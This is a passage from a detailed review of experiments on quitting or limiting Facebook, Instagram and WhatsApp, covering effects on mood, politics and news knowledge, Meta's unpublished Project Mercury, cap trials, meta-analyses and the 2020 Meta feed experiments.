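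Payment again had a lasting effect on habits, this time measured with Meta's own records. Allcott and colleagues found that, from the end of the deactivation until late December, the six-week groups spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control groups.

### Where the time went

More than a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Deactivating Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but total app time fell by only 9 minutes because people spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including 4 minutes a day on Instagram. Deactivating Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, but total app time did not change significantly. In both cases, people spent a few more minutes a day on each of several other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsers.

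This differs from the 2018 result, in which people reported spending less time on other social media as well. The tracked figures are more reliable than people's memories, but they don't cover computers or television, and people who agree to be tracked may not be typical.

The Instagram experiment mostly compares Instagram with the other apps people opened instead. If people had put their phones down, better mood might have come from sleep, exercise or company, but they gained hardly any extra time for those things.

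### How people felt

The researchers asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, with five answers from "never" to "all of the time", and combined the three into an index. In the table, positive numbers mean deactivation helped. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if deactivation did nothing, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant by the usual standard.

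| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.041 SD (p = 0.016) |
| Happier | 0.064 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.044 SD (p = 0.030) |
| Less depressed | 0.039 SD (p = 0.018) | 0.026 SD (p = 0.156) |
| Less anxious | 0.028 SD (p = 0.110) | 0.024 SD (p = 0.205) |

The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09 SD for the Facebook index and 0.01 to 0.07 SD for Instagram. Both intervals exclude a large average effect of five more weeks away. Allcott and colleagues calculate that seven earlier, smaller experiments, including the one from 2018, had a weighted average effect of 0.11 SD, which is above both 2020 intervals. However, the earlier control groups mostly hadn't just had a week off, as the 2020 groups had.

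The Instagram result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The team had preregistered 61 main and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and some were bound to look significant by chance. The researchers therefore calculated a q-value for each result and accepted those at 0.05 or below, a threshold at which they would expect about 5% of the accepted results to be false. Facebook's effect on mood passes, with a q-value of 0.002, but Instagram's fails, at 0.139. The unadjusted p-value is reasonable for a reader who only wants to know about Instagram and mood, but not for one searching all the outcomes for any effect.

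By chance, the people assigned to six weeks off Facebook started out in a worse mood than the control group. This imbalance would have made deactivation look less helpful, but the analysis adjusts for each person's starting mood, as the researchers had planned before they saw the data.

An effect of 0.060 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times as much. But the control groups' mood was only 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, so leaving Facebook offset most of that drop.

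### Young women on Instagram

Women aged 18 to 24, a group that critics particularly worry about, gained the most from leaving Instagram. Their mood improved by 0.111 SD (p = 0.002), which implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.18. The estimates for young men, older women and older men were less than half as large, and none was statistically significant. On Facebook, by contrast, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger adults.

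The researchers did not preregister these comparisons. They also compared people by starting mood, amount of use, political activity, education and whether they had decided how to vote, so one or two striking differences could be chance. The test for differences among the four Instagram groups gave p = 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. However, the finding matches a specific concern people had raised about Instagram well before the experiment, so it isn't an explanation made up after seeing the results. It is a good hypothesis for another trial to test, but considerably weaker evidence than the overall Facebook result.

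Neither experiment included anyone under 18, so the data can't show whether a result for 20-year-old women also applies to 14-year-old girls.

Heavy users did not gain significantly more than light users in either year. If the harm grew steadily with time on the platform, people who gave up two hours a day should have benefited more than people who gave up twenty minutes. Neither experiment supports such a relationship, but the subgroups are too small to rule it out.

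### What changed politically in 2020

The clearest political effect was that people were less politically active online. Deactivating Facebook lowered an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations and deactivating Instagram lowered it by 0.090, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change significantly, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

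Deactivating Facebook lowered the overall knowledge index by an insignificant 0.033 SD. Allcott and colleagues then looked separately at the two kinds of knowledge in the index. People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD, which agrees with the 2018 result. They seemed to be better at telling true claims from false ones in circulation, by 0.042 SD. For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots.

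The evidence that deactivating Facebook reduced people's knowledge of the news is strong. Deactivation may also have made them better at resisting false claims, but that result had a q-value of 0.132, which didn't meet the researchers' standard, and the 2018 study found no such gain. If both effects are real, people were getting both news and misinformation from Facebook, and leaving it reduced their exposure to each.

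Estimates of polarization were smaller than in 2018:

| Effect of deactivation (95% confidence interval) | Facebook 2018 | Facebook 2020 | Instagram 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue polarization | −0.10 SD (−0.17 to −0.03) | Within 0.04 SD of zero | Within 0.04 SD of zero |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 SD (−0.14 to 0.02) | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |

The 2018 and 2020 Facebook results on issue polarization barely overlap. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people encounter political argument everywhere during a presidential election, so leaving one platform matters less. The 2020 survey questions also covered different issues, including mask rules and unemployment benefits. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The larger 2020 experiment gives the better estimate for a presidential election, but it doesn't show that the 2018 result was wrong for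 the midterms.

The researchers describe the effects on affective polarization as close to zero, but that description is debatable. By one estimate they cite, affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The estimated effect of −0.031 SD would undo about a year and a half of that growth, and the confidence interval for Facebook extends to nearly three years' worth. That isn't trivial for five weeks away from one app. But the effect did not pass the q-value threshold on either platform, so it may not exist.

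Deactivation also had no detectable effect on whether people thought the election was legitimate, and the confidence intervals rule out changes larger than 0.04 SD. But participants got their accounts back the day after the election, so the experiment covered little of the period when claims of a stolen election spread most widely.

The most contentious result is probably the effect on how people voted. The researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with a confidence interval from −0.046 to −0.005. This is equivalent to 1.3% of Trump's voters switching to Biden, or 2.6% of them staying at home. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but the estimate's q-value was 0.076, above the preregistered threshold of 0.05.

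The estimate has some weak support from the 2018 study, in which support for Republican candidates for Congress fell by 0.07 SD, a result that also narrowly missed significance. About 20% of the control group in 2020 voted differently from how they had planned to, so some influence was possible. But people's opinion of Trump fell by only 0.013 SD, and a change that small would normally go with less than a third of the estimated effect on votes. Even if the effect is real, the ranking system may not have caused it. Trump's campaign may have made better use of Facebook than Biden's did, through advertising or its supporters' posts.

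### Project Mercury and the problem of expectations

Meta had already run its own deactivation study but did not publish it. The study became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. According to *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited internal documents about a project code-named Mercury, in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen. According to the documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others).

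The lawyers allege that Meta then stopped the work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Some employees disagreed. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was flawed. In posts quoted in a CNBC report on Newsio, he said it had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said that published deactivation studies show the same thing, and that none of this reveals the actual effect of using the platform. Fast Company reported that Stone called this problem "expectation effects". According to Legal Reader, he said that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study, designed to see whether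 researchers could overcome these effects, and that Meta ended the project because the pilot had not done so.

The objection is serious because participants know they have left Facebook. In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they have the real pill or a placebo, so both groups expect the same benefit. People who have read for years that social media makes them miserable may feel better after quitting because they expect to, or may remember the month as better than it was.

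Stone and the staff researcher may both be right, because they were answering different questions. If Meta chose at random who would leave Facebook, the break did cause people to report feeling better. But they may have reported this because they were off Facebook or because they believed that being off it would help.

The people who improved had thought Facebook was bad for them, which can be explained in two ways. Their belief may have produced the improvement, or they may have been right. Similarly, in the 2018 study, people who had a good opinion of Facebook beforehand were less likely to say that leaving had done them good. Both explanations fit that result equally well.

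The published experiments address part of the problem. In 2018, 35% of participants in each group thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook was harmful, and the effects were not significantly different for those participants. This is evidence that people weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, but it doesn't test whether their own hopes changed how they felt. In 2020, everyone took at least a week off, which helps in a similar way because both groups knew they were in a deactivation study. Still, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks may have expected more from the break than people who gave it up for one.

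Expectations also don't easily explain every result. A general belief that social media is bad should have improved people's 2018 answers about loneliness along with the rest, but those answers hardly changed. A better test would vary expectations as well as access, for example by telling some participants that most people enjoy the break and others that most people miss Facebook. If only the first group benefited, Stone would have a strong case.

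Mercury adds little to the estimate of how much Facebook affects mood. Insurance Journal's account gives the direction of the changes but not the number of participants, effect sizes or margins of error. The underlying documents were not public when the story appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, not to unsealing itself. The account also comes from one side of a lawsuit. The title of Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) indicates that the lawyers were trying to stop the companies from winning without a trial, which gave them a strong reason to choose the most damaging passages.

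Without the data, outsiders can't tell whether Mercury found an effect of 0.05 SD or 0.5 SD, or whether it had a proper control group. They also can't check Stone's explanation, which depends on when Meta asked people about their beliefs, how the pilot tried to neutralize those beliefs and what happened to participants who had thought well of Facebook. Outsiders also need the data to assess another of the plaintiffs' charges, that Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify harm to teenage girls while it held evidence of harm. The news account doesn't give the ages of Mercury's participants, and a study of adults would not have measured harm to teenage girls.

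The study's soundness doesn't by itself determine whether Meta should have published it. Other researchers could have learned from a failed attempt to control for expectations and might have avoided the same problem.

### What else disappears with the feed

Several effects of leaving Facebook probably have little to do with how it orders posts. People signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics because they had lost a place to do so. They knew less about current events once they stopped seeing links to news there. A chronological Facebook would still have had the petitions and the links, so these results reflect the loss of access to the platform and are almost no evidence about the effects of its ranking.

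The mood results are harder to explain. Politics doesn't seem to be the main cause, even though the 2020 experiment took place during a bitter campaign. Political content made up about 6% of what people saw on Facebook that year, and politically active participants did not benefit significantly more than others. Since people who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones, Allcott and colleagues conclude that the effects came mostly from differences between the platform and the apps people replaced it with.

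Engagement ranking could be one of those differences, but TikTok and YouTube, where some of the time went, also rely heavily on it. If every ranked feed did the same harm per minute, someone who swapped twenty minutes of Instagram for twenty minutes of TikTok would feel no better, and the experiment would find no effect however harmful ranking was. The small effect of leaving Instagram is therefore compatible with substantial harm from ranked feeds in general. It is also compatible with ranking doing no harm, if people were bothered by something particular to Instagram, such as flattering holiday photos of people they know.

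Participants also quit the platform while their friends stayed. They missed invitations and conversations that might have moved elsewhere if everyone had left, so the experiments may understate how much better off people would be without it. The experiments could also overstate this benefit, since participants could still hear the news from friends who stayed.

Some of Facebook's effect on mood may predate ranking. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with an estimate by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when the site had no news feed to rank. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, slightly more than people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020.

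## Trials of reduced use and trials outside the United States

A daily cap lets people keep some of what they would lose by quitting, such as friends' news and group events. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, only the impulsive scrolling late in a visit wastes the user's time. If a cap mostly cuts that scrolling, people should gain more for each minute they give up than they would by quitting.

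### Daily caps for young adults

The best-known trial of a cap on social media use, *No More FOMO* (Hunt, Marx and colleagues, 2018), was small. It monitored 143 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania for a week, then randomly assigned some of them to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. After three weeks, these students were less lonely than those who carried on as usual. They were also less depressed, although the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* attributes that gain to students who started with high levels of depression.

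The capped group and the control group did not differ significantly in anxiety, self-esteem, fear of missing out or support from other people (HealthDay, 2018). Anxiety and fear of missing out fell in both groups, so without a control group the drop would have looked like a benefit of the cap. Hunt and colleagues suggest that tracking one's own use may help by itself.

Hunt later said that about an hour a day "seems to be the sweet spot", as quoted in The Hospitalist. The 2018 trial tested only one cap, so it could not identify the best amount of use. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson points out that the trial was not preregistered, and argues in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) that the researchers' expectations may have produced a false positive.

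Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada have since run four preregistered experiments on caps on social media use, published in 2026. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first three, which took place in late 2022 with 644 people under 30 in Canada, the United States and Britain. Participants sent in weekly iPhone Screen Time screenshots, so the researchers didn't have to rely on memory. After a week of normal use, the researchers asked some participants to limit their top three social apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks.

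The first experiment also had one group that was limited to 30 minutes and could interact only with people they knew offline. Another group had a generous cap of three hours, to test whether monitoring alone improved wellbeing. The second experiment also compared people who used their real names online with people who stayed mostly anonymous. In the third, some participants applied the cap to the three apps they thought affected their mental health most, which were largely the ones they used most.

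None of these caps meaningfully improved depression, anxiety, loneliness, mood or the other measures of wellbeing, but hardly anyone kept to them. Participants started at nearly three hours a day, and those with caps cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Of the 346 people in the capped groups who sent in later data, 10% stayed under 30 minutes in at least one week, and fewer than 5% did so in two.

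In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the cap to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of the participants with a cap did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The capped group's use and wellbeing did not differ significantly from the control group's.

The Carleton experiments would probably have missed the expected effect of a small cut in use, and they provide almost no information about a cut from three hours to 30 minutes. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, spending an hour a day less on Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD. If the benefit is proportional to time, a cut of 12 to 29 minutes a day would improve wellbeing by roughly 0.02 to 0.04 SD. Even if all 644 people had been in a single trial, with half of them capped, a simple comparison of the two halves would have had a margin of error of about 0.15 SD.

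Analyzing only the 35 or so people who complied wouldn't solve the problem, because people who can cut their social media use by five-sixths when asked are probably unusual. Hunt's students averaged about an hour a day beforehand, so the same cap required them to cut their use by only half.

The intention-to-treat result is still useful to a doctor or a university thinking of recommending a cap. Howard told the Association for Psychological Science that there is no reason to expect such a request to work on young adults who aren't especially motivated to change. Ferguson is right that preregistration makes the Carleton results more trustworthy than Hunt's, but a trial in which use fell by 20 minutes doesn't test the effect of a two-hour cut.

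Other researchers have had better compliance. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, a 30-minute cap reduced participants' social media use from 84 minutes a day to 20, as measured by a tracking app on their phones, while the control group stayed at about 80. The capped group's mental health did not improve. This is better evidence against a benefit than the Carleton null, because participants did cut their use. But if an hour less a day improves mental health by 0.09 SD, a simple two-group trial would need nearly 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and this trial was far smaller.

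Results look more favourable among people who are already struggling. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) describes a trial with 220 emotionally distressed young people, who improved on all three measures in its title. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reports a similar benefit for young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. These trials and Hunt's result for the most depressed students suggest that an average over all users may hide a larger benefit for some. But the participants knew they were cutting back, so their expectations may have influenced the results, a problem Meta also raised about Project Mercury.

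There is less evidence on children. The British government commissioned pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds, including one that limited social media to 15 minutes a day. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) presents the pilots as qualitative research, which can show how teenagers experienced the restrictions but can't measure an effect on their mental health.

### Habit and self-control

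A limit that people choose and their phone enforces may work better than a request. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) tested such limits alongside a cash reward between March and July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Together these took up 153 minutes a day at the start.

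The researchers wanted to separate two parts of what economists call addiction. One is habit, meaning that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, meaning that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus for using the six apps less over three weeks, equivalent to $2.50 for each hour saved, up to $150. If people simply respond to money, their use should rise again when the payments stop. To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. Most people could "snooze" a limit, usually after a delay. The researchers randomized the two treatments independently, so some people got both.

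| | Bonus | Self-chosen limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use while in force | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
| First three weeks after payment ended | −19 minutes | Limits still in force |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes | Limits still in force |
| Time moved to other phone apps | None detectable | 12 minutes a day |
| Wellbeing | +0.09 SD (p = 0.026) | +0.04 SD (p = 0.18) |

The bonus had a lasting effect, which is evidence of habit. About 89% of the people offered the tool set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The limits are evidence of imperfect self-control, because people without this problem would have no reason to restrict themselves.

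Habit and misjudging how long they will spend on the apps could both help to explain why people feel better after quitting. The misjudgment seems to be small. The control group underestimated its future use by 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. Habit has a larger effect, and people know about it but don't act on it. People offered the bonus correctly predicted that it would go on reducing their use after it ended. Yet when they learned of it three weeks in advance, they barely cut back early to make the paid period easier. In the second half of those three weeks, they used the apps for 2 minutes a day less than the control group. The researchers' model predicts a reduction of 16 minutes for someone who takes habit fully into account.

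Allcott and colleagues used both treatments to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. They began by assuming that the limits removed all temptation. Use fell by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks of the limits, so temptation directly adds that much. Habit then adds more. From the way the bonus effect faded, the researchers inferred that an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, or about 0.49 in total. That extra use strengthens the habit further, so in the long run the direct effect nearly doubles:

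24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes and the source of the claim that self-control problems cause almost a third of social media use.

About half of that figure is measured, and the other half comes from the model. The researchers also acknowledge that one of the model's predictions failed. If habit worked as they assumed, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. However, the limits probably left some temptation in place because people could snooze them, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave a share larger than 31%. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same three economists, reports that the effect varied widely around the average, from below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to above 100 minutes for 13%.

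The experiment didn't change how the apps ordered posts, so it can't show how much of the temptation comes from engagement ranking. People set their tightest limits on Facebook, with web browsers second, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. A browser has no ranked feed of its own, though people may use it to open sites that have one.

The overuse also seems to cost people less than the platforms are worth to them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. That is close to what participants would pay for the limits and far less than the $100 the median user wanted in 2018 to give up Facebook for four weeks.

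The bonus improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD, the same as leaving Facebook did in 2018, and saved a similar amount of time. There is therefore no sign that cutting down does more good per minute than quitting, which the potato-chip model would suggest, although both estimates have wide margins of error. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Correcting for testing several outcomes raises the p-value for wellbeing from 0.026 to 0.09.

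Both treatments reduced people's reports of losing sleep to their phones, using them mindlessly or struggling to put them down. Across all the survey measures combined, the benefits were two to three times as large for people who had wanted to cut back or had shown more signs of addiction at the start. This may help explain the contrast with Carleton, where the researchers gave everyone the same cap. But the self-chosen limits cut use by about as many minutes as the Carleton caps did, and only the payments produced a large change.

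### Why the pooled results disagree

Meta-analyses have added to the disagreement in this field, although combining the results of many trials should help when each is too small to be informative. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that the effect of social media on mental health was not statistically different from zero.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch, who argue that social media is a major cause of teenage mental illness, objected that Ferguson had mixed short trials with longer ones. Someone who gives up Instagram for a day may feel restless and cut off, as a smoker feels worse on the first day without cigarettes. Averaging one-day and three-week trials could therefore hide a real benefit. They also argue that experiments on individuals don't show what would happen if a whole group of friends cut back together.

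Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed the same 27 studies by length. Trials that lasted at least a week showed a benefit of about 0.16 SD. This supports the withdrawal argument, but trial length was not randomised, and longer trials may differ in whom they recruited, how much they paid participants and what they measured. If the benefit simply grew with time, the six-week experiment in 2020 should have found a large one. It found 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram, although its control group had also stayed off the platform for a week.

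The results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) pools ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants and reports a benefit for depression. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, covered 32 trials and looked at wellbeing more broadly. They found a statistically significant improvement, but it was small and varied between trials, and they called it "only weak support" for restricting social media.

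The most favourable recent estimates come from *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 analysis of 35 studies with 7,160 participants. Most of the trials lasted one to three weeks and involved college-age people.

| Outcome | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.36 SD | 0.10 to 0.63 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.22 SD | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.19 SD | 0.05 to 0.34 |
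| Stress | 0.15 SD | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Fear of missing out | 0.14 SD | 0.04 to 0.24 |

Longer trials also showed larger effects on depression. The benefit for anxiety was larger where people had used social media more to begin with. Neither of the big American deactivation experiments found this pattern.

These estimates are several times those from the 2020 experiment, and one reason may be the choice of trials. The analysis accepted only trials whose control groups faced no restriction, which ruled out the 2020 experiment. The Facebook part of that experiment alone had more than twice the analysis's total of 7,160 participants. The rule is sensible, but it leaves out the most precise evidence available.

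The 35 remaining studies averaged about 205 people each. A trial of that size with two equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.27 SD, so a small true effect reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results, pooling such trials would exaggerate the benefit too. I², which measures how much results differ between trials beyond chance, was above 75% for several outcomes, so a single average may describe few of the trials well.

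The same analysis estimates that a short worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate goes well beyond the evidence, because it applies results from a few weeks in mostly college-aged volunteers to billions of people. Many of those people would ignore the cap, as many participants did at Carleton.

Ferguson cites three meta-analyses with null or weak results and takes them as a sign that the experimental case against social media has failed. But one of the three, by Burnell and colleagues, found a small, statistically significant benefit, which is different from no benefit. The larger trials deserve the most weight, and their results suggest an average improvement of about 0.05 to 0.1 SD. Haidt and Rausch's claim that very short trials are misleading has better support than their claim that longer ones reveal a large effect. Testing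 their argument about whole groups would require experiments that randomize groups, such as schools, instead of individuals.

### Bosnia, Cyprus and WhatsApp

Most of these participants lived in rich, English-speaking countries. Critics might expect social media to do more harm in places with a recent history of ethnic violence, and people there to benefit more from leaving it.

In July 2019, Nejla Ašimović and colleagues randomly assigned Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate or keep their accounts for a week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when ethnic tension tends to be high. People who deactivated reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed on Facebook, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. As in the American experiments, people who deactivated also knew less about the news, and there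 were signs that they felt better.

The worsening seemed to come from people who had little contact with other ethnic groups offline. If someone's neighbours and friends all belong to one group, Facebook may be one of the few places they meet anyone else, so leaving it would remove friendly contact along with hostile posts. This explanation is plausible, but it came from comparing subgroups after an unexpected result.

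The team then repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which has long been divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Overall, leaving Facebook had no significant effect on attitudes toward the other group. But among participants recruited in 2021, the effect again depended on how mixed their offline contacts were. The finding that leaving Facebook generally worsens ethnic attitudes therefore did not replicate, but results from both countries give some support to the idea that the effect depends on whom people meet offline.

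WhatsApp is a useful comparison because it has no ranked feed, and messages spread through private and group chats. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* describes coordinated trials in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks before each country's elections, researchers gave participants an incentive either to avoid photos, videos and other multimedia on WhatsApp or to limit their use of the app to 10 minutes a day.

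Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also kept up less with political news. Their political attitudes did not shift. They reported better wellbeing, particularly if they replaced WhatsApp with offline activities.

The American deactivation experiments found much the same pattern. Since it also appears on WhatsApp, which has no engagement ranking, the same results on Facebook are not by themselves evidence that ranking is the cause. They could come from getting away from arguments, notifications or the phone itself, though ranking may still add to the harm on Facebook.

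### One design in 23 countries

These countries are hard to compare because each trial used a different platform, treatment and set of questions. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to run the same experiment in 23 countries. More than 8,000 people would take part, and those in the treatment group would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers would measure wellbeing, news knowledge, exposure to online hostility and attitudes toward other groups, and test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

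*Nature* accepted the study in principle after reviewers assessed its methods and a pilot with 894 people in three countries. The main data collection was due to run throughout 2026. Reviewers will then check whether the team followed its plan, and a null result will not count against publication. This removes one of the main doubts about the older trials, that exciting results may have been more likely to be published.

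With 8,000 people in two equal groups, the experiment could measure an average effect to within about 0.04 SD, which is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 0.09 SD, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment, from zero. Each country would have only about 350 participants and a margin of error of around 0.2 SD, so a ranking of countries by how much social media harms them would mostly reflect chance. Comparisons between broad groups, such as richer and poorer countries, should be more reliable. Compliance will also matter, because if participants reduce their use only slightly during the two weeks, the researchers will have Carleton's problem on a larger scale.

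Rathje and colleagues also plan to ask academics and members of the public to predict the results. They have left the pilot's findings out of the public version of their plan to avoid influencing those predictions.

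## Feed changes on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election

The partnership that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also changed other users' feeds. For three months around the presidential election, researchers switched off engagement ranking for some users, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. These changes greatly altered what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarization.

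### How the partnership worked

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 colleagues. They could pick only people who had worked with Meta through an earlier data-sharing project, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta agreed to reject them only if they were infeasible or raised legal or privacy problems. Meta's staff changed the feeds, and NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, did the fieldwork with participants. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. They took no pay from Meta, which spent $20 million on the project, according to The Dispatch.

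The academics did not have the raw data on individual users. Meta would have given it to them only if they became temporary employees. The academics reviewed the code that Meta wrote to process the data. They could also watch by screen share while Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission". One of the reasons he gave in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, was that Meta would not let the academics invent new kinds of feed. This restriction is broader than the veto Princeton SPIA describes, unless Meta counted new engineering work as infeasible. It limited the team to testing fairly blunt changes, such as switching ranking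 off. Even if those changes do not reduce polarization, a better-designed ranker might.

In another of Wagner's examples, Meta refused to give one team individual-level data on which users follow each other. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

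Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experimental papers first among the 17 planned. They had told Wagner they expected the experiments to be the least likely to show large effects. But experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, which is reason enough to start with them. The order of publication can't bias any single estimate, although it meant the project's first headlines were mostly about Facebook having little effect.

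### Switching off the ranking

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the default ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that only 1.3% of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw the project's invitation agreed to take part. People in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted the results on attitudes to make them representative of users in general.

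People with a chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they liked, shared and commented less. Iyer puts the drop in time at 73%, but this appears to be how much more time the control group spent than the average user. Some of the time went to other apps. Over the whole study, people spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok (up 36%, or about 1.5 minutes a day) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (up 20%, or about 4 minutes a day).

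The chronological feed on Facebook contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the default feed, but almost half as much uncivil content. Political and untrustworthy content also increased on Instagram. Guess told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that untrustworthy sources normally supplied less than 3% of what participants saw on Facebook, so even after the increase they supplied about 5% at most.

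The fall in uncivil content fits the case against engagement ranking and resembles Milli and colleagues' later finding that Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured angry tweets. The rise in untrustworthy content does not fit that case, but the chronological feed also lacked the default feed's filters against posts that classifiers had flagged, so the trial can't isolate the effect of engagement prediction.

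Guess and colleagues had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce issue polarization, affective polarization, and how much people learned about the campaign. They found no significant change in any of these on either platform, or in self-reported political participation. One possible reason is spillover from participants' friends, who still had ranked feeds. A post that spread because of the ranking could reach a chronological feed when a friend shared it.

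### Removing reshared posts

A reshare is a post that someone passes on to their own friends or followers. Most viral content on Facebook spreads this way. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from some users' feeds for the same three months. About 23,000 people took part.

Time on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% more than the average American user's to 64% more. People also clicked and reacted less, but they didn't move to other social platforms in significant numbers. The share of the feed made up of friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8 points and the share from Pages (the public profiles of organizations and public figures) rose by 2.

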